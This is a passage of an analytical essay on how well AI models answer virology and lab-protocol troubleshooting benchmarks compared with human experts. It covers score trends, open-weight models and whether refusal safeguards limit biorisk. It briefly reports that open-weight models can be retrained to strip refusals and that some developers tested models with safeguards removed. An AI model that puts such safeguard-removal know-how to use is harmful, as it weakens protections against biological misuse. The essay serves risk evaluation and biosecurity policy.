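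SecureBio noticed "a few consistent cases" in which models disagreed with the experts' answer, and it began to consider how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. A few disputed answers out of 322 cannot account for a gap of more than 20 points, but they matter more as scores rise. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat every expert who had taken the VCT, yet it scored only 52.0%. Some of the remaining 48% may be errors in the answer key. Finding them may take more than further expert opinion, and in many cases would require new lab work.

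SecureBio has since revised the test. Reflection AI describes a July 2026 version with 279 questions, 107 text-only and 172 with images. It does not explain why the test is shorter, so it is unclear whether the revision dealt with the disputed answer keys. Scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable, although the experts' average on the text questions was similar, at 22.0% in Meta's report and 21.1% in Reflection AI's.

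Consensus answer keys also make the ban on consulting colleagues more important. The virologists who took the VCT had to match answers that several people had agreed on, but they could not ask around, unlike the PhD students in SecureBio's account.

The earlier illustration suggests how much this could matter. Suppose three virologists each judge 74% of statements correctly, make their mistakes independently and settle each statement by majority vote. The group will be right on about 83% of statements and score about 40%, close to o3. Five virologists would score about 54%, more than o3. Real colleagues would gain less because people who trained in the same field share some of the same mistakes, but they could also argue with each other instead of only voting.

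Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant, made in March 2025, for a study of how a group of experts performs on the VCT. Whether a model should be compared with a group or a single expert depends on who is using it. A student in a busy laboratory can ask many colleagues for help, so the group is the better comparison. An amateur working at home may not know even one virologist, so a model that matches a single specialist would be a large improvement for her.

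### Whether "Google-proof" means tacit

SecureBio calls the VCT its "flagship tacit knowledge benchmark". According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, the questions are "Google-proof" and so require tacit knowledge that people cannot easily find by searching the web.

The search test alone cannot support that conclusion, because the searchers may have missed published answers. A person without training may not know the technical name for what she is looking at. She may open the right page and not understand it, or find half of the answer in one paper and never find the other half.

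The experts' scores are stronger evidence than the search test. The experts knew the technical names and had the internet and up to half an hour for each question, but still got most of the questions wrong. Either the answers are hard to find even for someone who knows where to look, or the answer keys are unreliable, and o3's success makes unreliable keys less likely. But the scores don't show whether the answers were never written down or were just hard to find, since a specialist with half an hour would also miss an answer buried in a patent.

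Each correct answer on the Virology Capabilities Test is a sentence that a virologist wrote and other virologists approved, so the test can only include know-how that somebody managed to put into words. SecureBio would probably accept this, since it thinks that models pieced their knowledge together from scattered texts. High scores are still strong evidence that models know more than what is in textbooks.

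The image questions come closest to that limit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's scientists could see that their cells were healthy but could not explain how they knew. A model that chooses the right statements about a photograph may be doing something similar, since the question requires it to recognise what the photograph shows but not to explain how. Image questions make up two-thirds of the original test, but Meta and Reflection AI used only the text questions, so their results do not measure whether a model can interpret images.

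The test's classification is also unsettled in Meta's report. A summary table lists the VCT under "Knowledge (Formal and Tacit)", but the results appear in the chapter on experimental design, which Meta defines as the ability to design and troubleshoot experiments. Troubleshooting is the safer description, because working out what went wrong counts as troubleshooting wherever the knowledge came from.

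In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) rate the VCT as much more informative than LAB-Bench, partly because its questions target tacit knowledge while LAB-Bench builds on published information. They point out that multiple-choice tests generally miss somatic tacit knowledge. But they add that other kinds of tacit knowledge exist, so anyone who regards tacit knowledge in general as a barrier should still take high scores seriously. That seems right, as long as high scores are not treated as proof of uplift, an inference Ho and Berg also doubt. They think a poor score would be a good sign that a model could give little dangerous help, but that a high score is hard to interpret.

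### Experts had already described the problem

AI Frontiers considers the VCT "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability", but Reflection AI notes that it does not directly measure success in the laboratory or how much a model improves a user's results. SecureBio did not claim to have measured either, and said when it published the test that studies in real laboratories would follow.

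The scores may not carry over to the laboratory, partly because an expert has already done some of the troubleshooting. The virologist who wrote the question knew what had gone wrong, or at least what her colleagues would suspect. She chose which facts to mention and left out dozens that did not matter, such as the brand of the tubes or who had used the machine the day before. If the question needed a picture, she chose one that showed the problem. The statements also include the right answers, so the reader only has to recognise them, not think of them.

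SecureBio replies that manuals and models can take a beginner as far as the hard problems, but a beginner who gets that far and is stuck may still be unable to describe how she got there. Zhang and colleagues' novices did far better on the VCT with models than without, but they too were given the experts' descriptions, so their results cannot show what happens when a beginner has to write her own.

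The VCT's questions also work without the list of statements, with people or models answering in their own words. This format would show whether a model can think of the cause as well as recognise it. Each question would still include the expert's description of the experiment.

In the PCR example, the most useful fact is that the control tube gave a good band, because this shows that the primers and the machine both work. A student might forget to run a control, or run one and not realise that the result matters. A good colleague would ask about the control before suggesting anything, but a model that replied with that question would get no marks under the VCT's scoring.

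## LAB-Bench's protocol questions and the tests that followed

The VCT's answer keys record what virologists agreed had gone wrong, and the virologists may sometimes have agreed on the wrong cause. Question writers can avoid this problem by introducing an error into a working protocol, because they then know exactly what the fault is. FutureHouse wrote the ProtocolQA questions in LAB-Bench this way in 2024. However, the right answers to such questions are already in print, a problem most of the later tests try to address.

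### How a ProtocolQA question works

The question writer changes something in a published protocol and describes the poor result of following the changed version. The model then picks a repair from a list. In a PCR, for example, the machine has to heat the tube to about 95°C in every cycle to separate the two strands of the DNA. A question writer could change 95 to 75, report that the gel shows no band, and offer four repairs, of which only heating to 95°C would help. The other three could be doubling the primers, running ten more cycles, and loading more of the product on the gel.

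LAB-Bench had 2,457 questions in eight categories when FutureHouse announced it in July 2024. Rodriques (2024), in *LAB-Bench*, explained that all were multiple choice because FutureHouse did not yet trust models to mark free-response answers in most categories. He also warned that a model can score above chance by ruling out unlikely options and guessing among the rest, without knowing how to work out the answer.

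In the first results, every model available at the time did much worse than people on nearly everything in LAB-Bench, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on one measure of reading tables. Most models scored well below people on ProtocolQA. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) point out in *LABBench2* that models have since come close to full marks or outscored people in several of the categories.

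The 2024 comparison was also uneven because people could use any tool except an AI chatbot, while the models had no tools. Rodriques said that ProtocolQA did not require tools, but a person who found the original protocol online could compare the two versions to see what had changed. Some of the human lead may have come from web search.

### What recalling the published text can achieve

A model could answer the PCR question by reasoning that the strands have to separate before the enzyme can copy them. It could also answer because nearly every PCR protocol it trained on gives a temperature near 95°C at that step, so 75°C looks out of place. The score is the same either way, but the second method doesn't require understanding why the experiment failed.

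FutureHouse published 80% of the LAB-Bench questions and kept 20% private to check whether models had learned the questions themselves. A much higher score on the public questions would indicate that a model had. The check is less useful for detecting whether a model has learned the protocols, since the private questions are presumably also based on published protocols.

High scores on ProtocolQA are therefore weak evidence that a model has unwritten know-how. They are still some evidence, because any laboratory's version of a protocol differs from the published one in many harmless ways, and someone has to judge which difference explains the result. Collins's laser builders needed the same judgement when they decided whether the electrodes required exact machining. In a ProtocolQA question, though, the writer has made sure that one difference is serious.

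In this format, the fault is also always in the written instructions. The student with the blank gel had followed her protocol correctly, but something in her stool extracts was blocking the enzyme, so comparing her protocol with the published one would not have revealed the problem.

### Writing the answer instead of choosing it

OpenAI rewrote 108 of the ProtocolQA questions so that the model has to explain in its own words how to fix the protocol. OpenAI (2025) described the method in its report on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because models could browse the web during the test, OpenAI blocked certain sites, ran a program to flag cheating, and checked the flagged attempts by hand.

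OpenAI also gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, which is low given that OpenAI calls the planted errors "egregious". Scientists probably do not know other laboratories' protocols by heart, and some may have proposed sensible changes that did not fix the planted error.

OpenAI also reports 54% for the experts' "consensus", which seems to mean their pooled answers. If so, consulting colleagues added about 12 points, less than in the idealised example of virologists voting on VCT answers.

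In August 2025 every model in OpenAI's comparison scored below the median scientist, and o3 came closest. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported the same result in December for newer models, including GPT-5.2-Codex. These results are too old to describe current models, and OpenAI ran the test again on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. But they show that recalling published text was not enough. The 2025 models had trained on far more protocols than any scientist could read, yet they could not match a typical scientist when they had to name the fix themselves.

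The same models did better against experts on multiple-choice questions. In the gpt-oss report, every model beat the average expert on SecureBio's virology questions and roughly four out of five experts on a private set about biological threats. OpenAI wrote the private set with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to test tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

Having a list of answers to choose from may help models more than it helps people. The tests also differ in subject, difficulty and the experts they used, so the answer format may be only part of the explanation. A student with a failed experiment has no such list, so the open-ended results are the better guide to what a model could do for her.

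### Protocols that are not online

Outside experts, including SecureBio, reviewed OpenAI's safety testing before it released gpt-oss. They recommended that OpenAI stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model was dangerous, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying that no other test gave the same information, but also built a new one from protocols that models were unlikely to have seen.

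For this test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had used in their own laboratories. OpenAI says none of these is available online. Some were adapted from publications, which was allowed as long as contributors significantly altered at least several steps. A model might recognise the published version, but this would help it less than in ProtocolQA and could even mislead it, since the published form of an altered step is no longer the right answer.

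The contributors wrote three questions for each of 52 protocols. The errors in these questions include mistakes in carrying out a step, such as poor homogenisation (failing to break up a sample until it is uniform). A beginner is more likely to make this kind of mistake than to copy down the wrong temperature, but may not realise there is anything to report.

Twelve other scientists with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its threshold. Every model it tested in August 2025 scored below this, with o3 again the best. The 80th percentile of twelve people is close to the third-highest score, so a model could miss the threshold and still beat a typical expert.

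Most of the twelve scientists got more than 60% of the questions wrong, even though they had PhDs and OpenAI had other experts review the questions. Perhaps much of the know-how about a protocol stays in the laboratory that uses it, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. Or perhaps many of the failures in the questions have several plausible explanations and the answer key lists only one.

For ProtocolQA2, part of LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues' experts took protocols from public collections or submitted their own, some of them unpublished, and introduced an error that would clearly ruin the result. The 125 questions use longer and more complicated protocols than the original ProtocolQA, and the model answers in its own words. In some questions, it has to find the error in a full document such as a PDF.

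Laurent and colleagues also tell the model to name only one important error, because models tend to suggest several changes. This makes the test harder in a useful way, since a beginner who receives six suggestions has to decide which to try first, and one who could do that would have little need for the model. But the rule also excludes answers that list two or three possibilities in order of likelihood, as an experienced colleague often would.

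Every model that Laurent and colleagues tested did worse on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench in every type of task the two share, including protocol troubleshooting. The researchers changed the answer format, the length of the protocols and the sources all at once, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from removing familiar text. They have also put the LABBench2 tasks online, so future models could learn the protocols that were unpublished when the experts submitted them.

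### Changes that scientists made in real work

All of these tests use invented errors. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is based instead on changes that scientists made for their own purposes. The team works at Benchling, whose software scientists use to record laboratory work. They compared published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted on Benchling, and turned the differences into 149 tasks from 96 protocols. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each task, and only highly rated tasks were kept.

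The right answer here departs from the published protocol, whereas in ProtocolQA the right answer restores the published text. The model is given the published protocol and internet access, so having memorized the protocol gives it no advantage.

Suppose that a scientist had adapted a standard PCR protocol for stool samples by diluting the extracts tenfold and adding a control tube with DNA known to work. The task might give the model the standard protocol and ask, in the words of someone planning the experiment, what to change for stool. A marking scheme lists the points a good answer should cover and gives each a weight. Each point earns 2 for full credit, 1 for partial credit or 0, and the score is

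score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of point i and sᵢ is the mark it earned. If the dilution has a weight of 3, the control 2 and a written record of the change 1, an answer that fully covers the dilution, partly covers the control and forgets the record scores (6 + 2 + 0)/12, or 67%. Under the VCT's all-or-nothing rule it would have scored zero.

Claude Opus 5 averaged 59.2%, with a margin of error of a little over two points. The other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lowest, in small part because it declined to answer about 7% of the time and got zero for each refusal.

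Only 29 of the 149 tasks are mainly about troubleshooting. More of them involve checking a plan for mistakes or interpreting a result, and 23 are mainly about what to write down. The overall score therefore measures general competence with protocols, and the breakdown by task type matters more here.

Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did comparatively well when they had to reason from experimental evidence to a conclusion. The models did worse when a task depended on an expert's sense of the "most likely" or "best" approach, and the researchers think this may be why they had more trouble with troubleshooting and adapting procedures. A student with four possible causes of a failure and enough sample for one more attempt needs that judgment, and would hope to get it from someone who has seen the same failure many times.

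The finding comes from an informal reading of the models' failures. Nobody scored the tasks in advance for how much tacit knowledge they required. The test also has no human baseline, which makes the finding hard to interpret. If experts disagree about the best approach, a second scientist might match the first one's choices no better than Claude Opus 5 did. The reviewers confirmed that the tasks and marking schemes were sound, but did not take the test themselves. The marking schemes also reflect what a scientist changed, which is not always what worked.

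SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests, yet it scored 47.1% on Benchling's tasks. That second score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. The model is far behind practising scientists if they would score 90% on the same tasks, but ahead of them if they would score 40%.

GPT-5.6 Terra marked every answer, including its own. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5 re-mark 20 tasks, it gave every model a higher score, by about 6 points on average and nearly 11 for itself. Claude Opus 5 came first under both markers, so its lead looks real, but the 59.2% could easily be several points too low or too high.

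Each model attempted each task ten times. If only the best of the ten answers counted, Claude Opus 5 would score 75.3%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, would rise from 45.7% to 62.8% and overtake GPT-5.6 Sol, which was more consistent and would reach only 57.5%. So the models can often produce a better answer than the one they usually give. An experienced scientist could pick a good answer from several, but a novice might not.

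### Errors that students made

A test from October 2026 uses mistakes that people made by accident. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written protocols into instructions for laboratory robots and human helpers. A robot would carry out a faulty protocol exactly as written, so the system first looks for errors and repairs them. To test this step, the researchers collected 259 mistakes from protocols by student teams in the iGEM competition, with corrections supplied by experts, and made a second set of 2,000 by planting errors in validated public protocols.

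BioLP-bench, which Ivanov published in 2024, had already measured something similar. Sivakumar and colleagues describe it as a test in which the model is given a protocol containing a deliberate critical mistake and has to identify the step responsible. Li and colleagues also require the model to fix the mistake without changing the rest of the protocol.

The models are given the aim of the experiment and the protocol, but no failed result, because nobody has run the experiment yet. This makes the task closer to proofreading than to troubleshooting. Having no symptom to reason from makes the error harder to find, though the search is easier in that the error is always somewhere in the text.

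Two models marked the repairs on the same scale of 0, 1 or 2, which the researchers converted to a score out of 100. Experts marked 30% of the answers as a check. Claude Opus 5 had the best average repair score of any model working directly from a prompt, but its results varied greatly with the kind of error:

| Planted error | Example | Named the kind of error correctly | Repair score (out of 100) |
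|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | Incubate at 4°C instead of 37°C | 79.4% | 61.2 |
| Inconsistent steps | Reagents for a different number of samples | 54.4% | 56.2 |
| Missing step | A step that later ones depend on | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount of buffer" instead of 500 microlitres | 47.4% | 25.3 |

The other models also did worst on vague instructions. Claude Opus 5 usually detected a missing step but was much less successful at supplying the correct one. It was better at correcting errors in the text than at filling in missing information.

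That is discouraging for anyone hoping that models will fill gaps in published methods like those that Errington and colleagues' replication team had to ask the original authors about. However, the scores probably understate what the models know. When a protocol calls for an appropriate amount of buffer, several amounts may work and the text may not show which one its author used, so a sensible scientist would ask. Li and colleagues designed their own system to leave such points to a human when the evidence doesn't settle them.

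The students' mistakes have an advantage over planted ones because a model that had already seen the protocols would have seen them with the mistakes included. It may well have seen some, since iGEM teams describe their projects on public web pages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 39.5 for its repairs on this set when working alone and 45.8 inside LabCompiler, which checks each repair and sends it back if it fails.

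The score rose again, to 55.5, when the system could consult notes from earlier practice. It had tried to repair 400 protocols with planted errors, compared its attempts with the correct versions, and written down general lessons. None of these protocols appeared in the test's planted-error questions. As in the tutoring experiment, a model had turned examples into useful advice. At least part of the skill of spotting a faulty protocol can evidently be put into words, though here another copy of the model read the advice.

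The notes helped more with recognising errors than with fixing them. On the students' protocols, LabCompiler's accuracy at naming the kind of error rose by about 22 points, from 54.4% to 76.8%, while its repair score rose by about 10. General lessons can teach a model to suspect a missing step, but the model still has to know the procedure to restore it.

### How the formats compare

| Test | Source of the error | Answer format | Human baseline | Best score and date |
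|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Writers altered published protocols | Multiple choice | People with any tool except AI chatbots | Most models well below people (July 2024) |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | Same as ProtocolQA | Own words | 42% median, 54% consensus, from 19 scientists | Below 42% (December 2025) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Experts added errors to protocols that are not online | Own words | 36.4% at the 80th percentile of 12 scientists | Below 36.4% (August 2025) |
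| ProtocolQA2 | Experts altered protocols, some unpublished | Own words, one error only | None reported | Below the same models' LAB-Bench scores (2026) |
| BenchBench-Protocol | None planted; tasks come from scientists' own changes | Own words, partial credit | None | 59.2%, Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) |
| LabCompiler, planted errors | Researchers altered public protocols | Repaired protocol, partial credit | None reported | 54.0, LabCompiler with notes; 45.4, Claude Opus 5 alone (October 2026) |
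| LabCompiler, students' errors | iGEM teams' own mistakes | Repaired protocol, partial credit | None reported | 55.5, LabCompiler with notes (October 2026) |

The scores in the last column are not comparable with one another. The 59.2% on Benchling's tasks is the average share of available credit that answers earned, and very few of those answers may have been complete. The tests with the most realistic sources also lack a human baseline, so they can rank models but cannot compare them with a working scientist.

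Benchling's test also allows only one reply. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that scientists normally go back and forth with a model, explaining what reagents, instruments and time they have, and think models might do better if they could ask for these details. The tasks come from changes people made under such limits, so a scientist may have chosen an enzyme only because it was already in the freezer. A model that recommends a better enzyme may then lose marks for good advice because it wasn't told what the lab had in stock.

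## How older models compare with newer ones

Models had caught up with specialists on the VCT by early 2024, but not on OpenAI's open-ended ProtocolQA questions by December 2025. Whether older models already had laboratory know-how therefore depends on which test one trusts, and on whether scores from different years can be compared.

### VCT scores since 2024

The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. SecureBio gives no exact score for it and no scores for models from 2023, so it is unclear how far behind the earlier models were. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, which placed it in the 75th percentile of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 37.6% and the 81st percentile the following spring, shortly before o3 reached 43.8%. SecureBio had not expected these results, and models that could beat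 its experts had been on the market for about a year by the time its test was ready.

This version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after OpenAI's first reasoning model but did not reason at length before answering, so models did not need that ability to match the experts. Reasoning seems to matter more for the higher scores that followed. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks VCT results, lists o1, an early reasoning model, at 35% and GPT-4.5, a very large model without extended reasoning that OpenAI released in February 2025, at 28%. Among models from before 2026, every score above 34% in the table below belongs to a model that can reason at length.

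The table combines SecureBio's and TakeOverBench's figures with scores that developers have published for their own and other companies' models.

| Released | Model | VCT score | Questions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Above the median expert | All 322 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | All 322 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 35% | Not stated |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31% | Not stated |
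| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 28% | Not stated |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | All 322 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | All 322 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 60% | Text only |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 40.7% | 101, text only |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | Not stated |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | 61% | Text only |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | Not stated |
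| 2026 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 56.4% | 107, text only, revised test |
| 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | Not stated |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | Not stated |

Scores have clearly risen, but newer models do not always score higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower than the model it replaced, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than o3, which was five months older.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%, "on a par with the performance of teams of the top human virologists". The individual expert scores came from three dozen virologists. The comparison with teams would be important if it is correct, but the article does not identify the models, the questions or the source of the team scores. The top of the range equals Grok 4.1's score on text questions alone, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio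 tested it a month earlier, so the range may combine results from different versions of the test.

The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) gives that model 67.4%, the highest score reported by a developer. This is about three times the experts' average, though all-or-nothing scoring again exaggerates the difference. On the earlier assumption of five independent statements per question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have misjudged about 20% of statements and Grok 4.6 about 8%. That would be a large practical improvement for a student relying on the model, even though both models had already beaten most or all of the specialists.

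### Why the scores are not like for like

Some of the rise comes from changes in the test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports results for text questions only. Grok 4.1 correctly answered 34% of LAB-Bench's questions about scientific figures, compared with 77% for people, so it would probably have scored below 61% on the full VCT, where two-thirds of the questions include an image. Leaving out the images does not seem to help the virologists, who averaged 22.0% on the text questions and 22.1% overall. Text-only results therefore probably overstate the models' lead.

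Reflection AI used SecureBio's shorter, revised test, while SpaceXAI does not state which version it used or whether it included the images.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes another test, a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, on which the average expert scores 40%. People easily confuse this test with the VCT. A score of 41% would barely beat the expert average on OpenAI's test but would be nearly double the expert average on the VCT. OpenAI does not explain why its experts scored so much higher, but more lenient marking may be the reason.

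Evaluations also differ in whether models can use the web. OpenAI let its models browse, while Reflection AI allowed models only one reply and no tools. The virologists who took the VCT could search the internet, so Reflection AI's comparison puts models at a disadvantage.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. Many companies train models to refuse questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. A model that refuses half the questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly scores 30%. On two tests related to the VCT, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but outscored a newer pre-release model on those they answered. Counting only answered questions helps, but those questions may be easier than the refused ones. xAI and SpaceXAI avoided the problem by testing their models with the safeguards removed.

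A model's score can depend on how long it works on each problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots results at several levels of effort instead of giving a single score. A new model at low effort could do worse than an old one at high effort, and many published comparisons omit the effort level.

With so many differences, small gaps between models from different reports mean very little. The choice of questions alone could easily produce a gap of five points. The rise from about 34% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to over 65% for the latest Grok models is too large to dismiss this way, but it isn't an exact measure of progress.

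### Open-weight models

Meta's results show how far open-weight models had come by 2025. In Meta's tests, its own Code World Model (CWM) scored 23.8% on the 101 text questions, level with the experts' 22.0% given a margin of error of about six points. This is surprising because CWM is a fairly small model built for programming, and the experts were virologists. Two much larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, did only slightly better, at 25.7% and 27.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which unlike those two reasons at length, scored 40.7%.

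The models that Reflection AI tested for its 2026 report on Beam, its own open-weight model, did better still. Beam scored 52%, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GLM-5.2 scored highest of the 13 models at 56.4%. With only 107 questions, these scores have a margin of error of nine to ten points, so the order of the leading models is mostly noise. GLM-5.2 beat its successor, GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3 only tied with the older Kimi K2.6. This lack of progress within model families may mean that open-weight models are approaching the limit of what the test can measure, particularly if some of its answer keys are wrong.

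SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test allows a more direct comparison of older and newer models, because Meta and Reflection AI both used its 200 text questions. It also covers routine laboratory work, such as the failed PCR in the earlier example. For reference, experts scored 33% on questions in their own fields.

| | Models Meta tested | Models Reflection AI tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 32.7% (CWM) | 43.2% |
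| Highest score | 47.4% (gpt-oss-120b) | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Number of models | 4 | 13 |

The best score rose by about 12 points between the two reports, roughly the gap between the experts and the best model of 2025. Kimi K3 had the highest score on this test even though it had shown no visible improvement on the VCT, which is another reason not to judge a generation of models by one test.

Open-weight models seem to trail closed ones by about a year on text-only VCT questions, although this is a rough estimate because the test was revised and the settings differed. In the summer of 2025, Grok 4 scored 60%, while gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released within weeks of it, scored 40.7%. A year later the best open-weight score had risen to 56.4%, close to Grok 4's.

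### ProtocolQA scores

Models took longer to catch up with people on ProtocolQA, which tests whether they can find the fix for a faulty protocol. In July 2024, most models scored well below people on the original multiple-choice version. xAI reported that Grok 4 had reached 76% a year later and that Grok 4.1 then reached 79%, the same as the human score. The four open-weight models that Meta tested on 82 selected questions still scored below the experts. Even CWM had matched virologists on the VCT, whereas much stronger models had only just matched people on ProtocolQA. This is partly because the people who took ProtocolQA scored far higher than the virologists who took the VCT.

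OpenAI's 2025 models scored below the median scientist's 42% on the open-ended version. In 2026, SpaceXAI reported scores of 87.0% for Grok 4.5 and 79.6% for Grok 4.6. If both companies used the same questions and comparable marking, models went in less than a year from scoring below a typical scientist to beating OpenAI's pooled experts, who scored 54%.

SpaceXAI and OpenAI may well have used the same questions, since SpaceXAI's percentages correspond to 94 and 86 correct answers out of 108, the number of questions in OpenAI's version. But SpaceXAI describes the task as identifying the single most important mistake, whereas OpenAI asks how to fix the procedure, and finding a mistake is often easier than fixing it, as Li and colleagues' results showed. SpaceXAI does not report its own human baseline or say whether the models could look up the original protocols. Most of LAB-Bench has also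 been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on the questions. Some of the improvement is probably real, but measuring how much would require a test on unpublished protocols.

Grok 4.6 answered eight fewer questions correctly than its predecessor, a difference that could be partly chance. But on SpaceXAI's combined set of practical multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, the score rose from 71.1% to 80.7%. Results were also mixed in 2025. On BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find the mistake in a written protocol, Grok 4 scored 47% and Grok 4.1 scored 37%, just below the experts' 38%, even though Grok 4.1 scored a point higher than Grok 4 on the VCT.

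BioLP-bench also shows that the VCT can be a misleading guide to what older open-weight models could do. gpt-oss-120b scored nearly twice as high as the experts on the VCT's text questions, but Meta measured it at 25.0% on BioLP-bench, about a third below the experts' score. The other three models scored between 12.5% and 17.7%. These models could recognise good advice about an experiment when shown it, but were bad at finding the fault in written instructions without a list of suggestions.

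If a student had suggested that her extracts were blocking the enzyme, an open-weight model from 2025 might therefore have supported that explanation. These results give less reason to expect that the model would have produced it without her suggestion, although giving it a failed result might have helped.

### Whether safeguards on new models protect much

Companies that release open-weight models often justify the release by comparing the new model with those people can already download. Meta released CWM partly because it did no better on these tests than existing open-weight models. OpenAI made a similar comparison before releasing gpt-oss, and Reflection AI did so for Beam. Reflection AI uses the term "marginal risk" for the danger a new model adds to what is already available.

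The same reasoning can be used to argue that teaching the next model to refuse achieves very little. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so if models from 2025 match experts, a person who gets a refusal from a new model can use an old one. Safeguards on the old models will not stop a determined person either. OpenAI accepts that people could retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. Many models also refuse little without retraining. Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models 398 high-risk requests that models are supposed to refuse, taken from a SecureBio test, and only three models refused more than 36% of them.

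The facts in this argument are mostly right. Its weak point is the assumption that once a model matches experts on the VCT, further improvement can't matter. The experts took the test alone and under a time limit, but in their own laboratories they can spend weeks on a problem, repeat experiments and ask colleagues. xAI warns that published human scores probably understate what experts can do in areas they know well. A model can therefore outscore a virologist on the test and still be a poor replacement for her.

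Improvement beyond the experts' level may also matter more than it appears to. Suppose a project succeeds only if the model gets three hard problems completely right. If its VCT score is treated as the chance of success on each problem, the project would succeed about 7% of the time with gpt-oss-120b, 18% with GLM-5.2 and 31% with Grok 4.6. These figures are only illustrative, since real problems allow second attempts and do not demand perfect answers, but they show how a model that already outperforms experts could still become more useful.

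New models can add the most where older ones were weakest, such as in open-ended troubleshooting. The open-weight models of 2025 were worse at this than experts, so a safeguard on a model that does it well could withhold help that people could not already get. This argument for safeguards is probably somewhat weaker in 2026. In Reflection AI's testing, Beam scored 37.9% on World-Class Biology, a set of questions about research scenarios that models answer in their own words, while biologists with PhDs average less than 14%. However, those questions require rare specialist knowledge, which is different from repairing an ordinary protocol. On Benchling's protocol tasks, Kimi K3 was still about 13 points behind Claude Opus 5.

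Another problem with the marginal-risk argument is that the standard keeps moving. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with a DeepSeek model from May 2025. SecureBio found that a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had retrained for harmful uses was generally more capable than that model. Partway through the testing, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were about as capable as the retrained gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that its model would not significantly advance what was available. That conclusion was fair at the time, but it depended on what competitors had released a few weeks earlier. If each company only has to stay close to the last release, open-weight models can go from 41% to 56% on the VCT in a year without any single release looking like a large step.

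Models can also refuse many high-risk requests without inconveniencing ordinary users much. In Reflection AI's test, Beam turned down about 65% of the high-risk requests and still answered 97% of the harmless ones. With so few harmless requests refused, a safeguard could be worthwhile even if it stops only people who give up easily. I expect the benefit to be small while most other open-weight models refuse so much less, and larger if more developers adopt similar safeguards.

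All of this assumes that a higher score means more help for the person asking, which neither side has established. If 2025-level models give beginners little practical help, their public availability for download does not show that the barrier has gone, and safeguards on better models could still matter. A score of 67% also does not prove that safeguards on a model with that score prevent anything. SpaceXAI places Grok 4.6 below its own safety thresholds for dangerous biological knowledge and expects it to give only limited practical help to someone with training. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* treats the connection between test results and real-world risk as a question that still needs work.

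In a small trial, Reflection AI asked 20 people without a scientific education to plan a hazardous biology project on paper, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The two models score almost the same on the VCT, more than double the experts' score. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores are some evidence that a model can do well on the VCT without making a beginner competent, but the trial could not measure uplift because it had no group working with only the internet.

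## What novices gain from a model over web search on written problems

In a study published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared how well novices using language models and novices with only web search did on eight sets of written biology problems. The model users did better on seven. SecureBio, which took part in the study, had built some of the tests, but the researchers who collected the data could see the answers only for two public sets.

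### How the study worked

Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through six of the sets over two months. Each person alternated between using models on one question and only the internet on the next. This design suits such a small group because an unusually able participant contributes to both conditions. However, people may learn some biology from a model and use it on the next question, which would make the models' advantage look smaller than it is.

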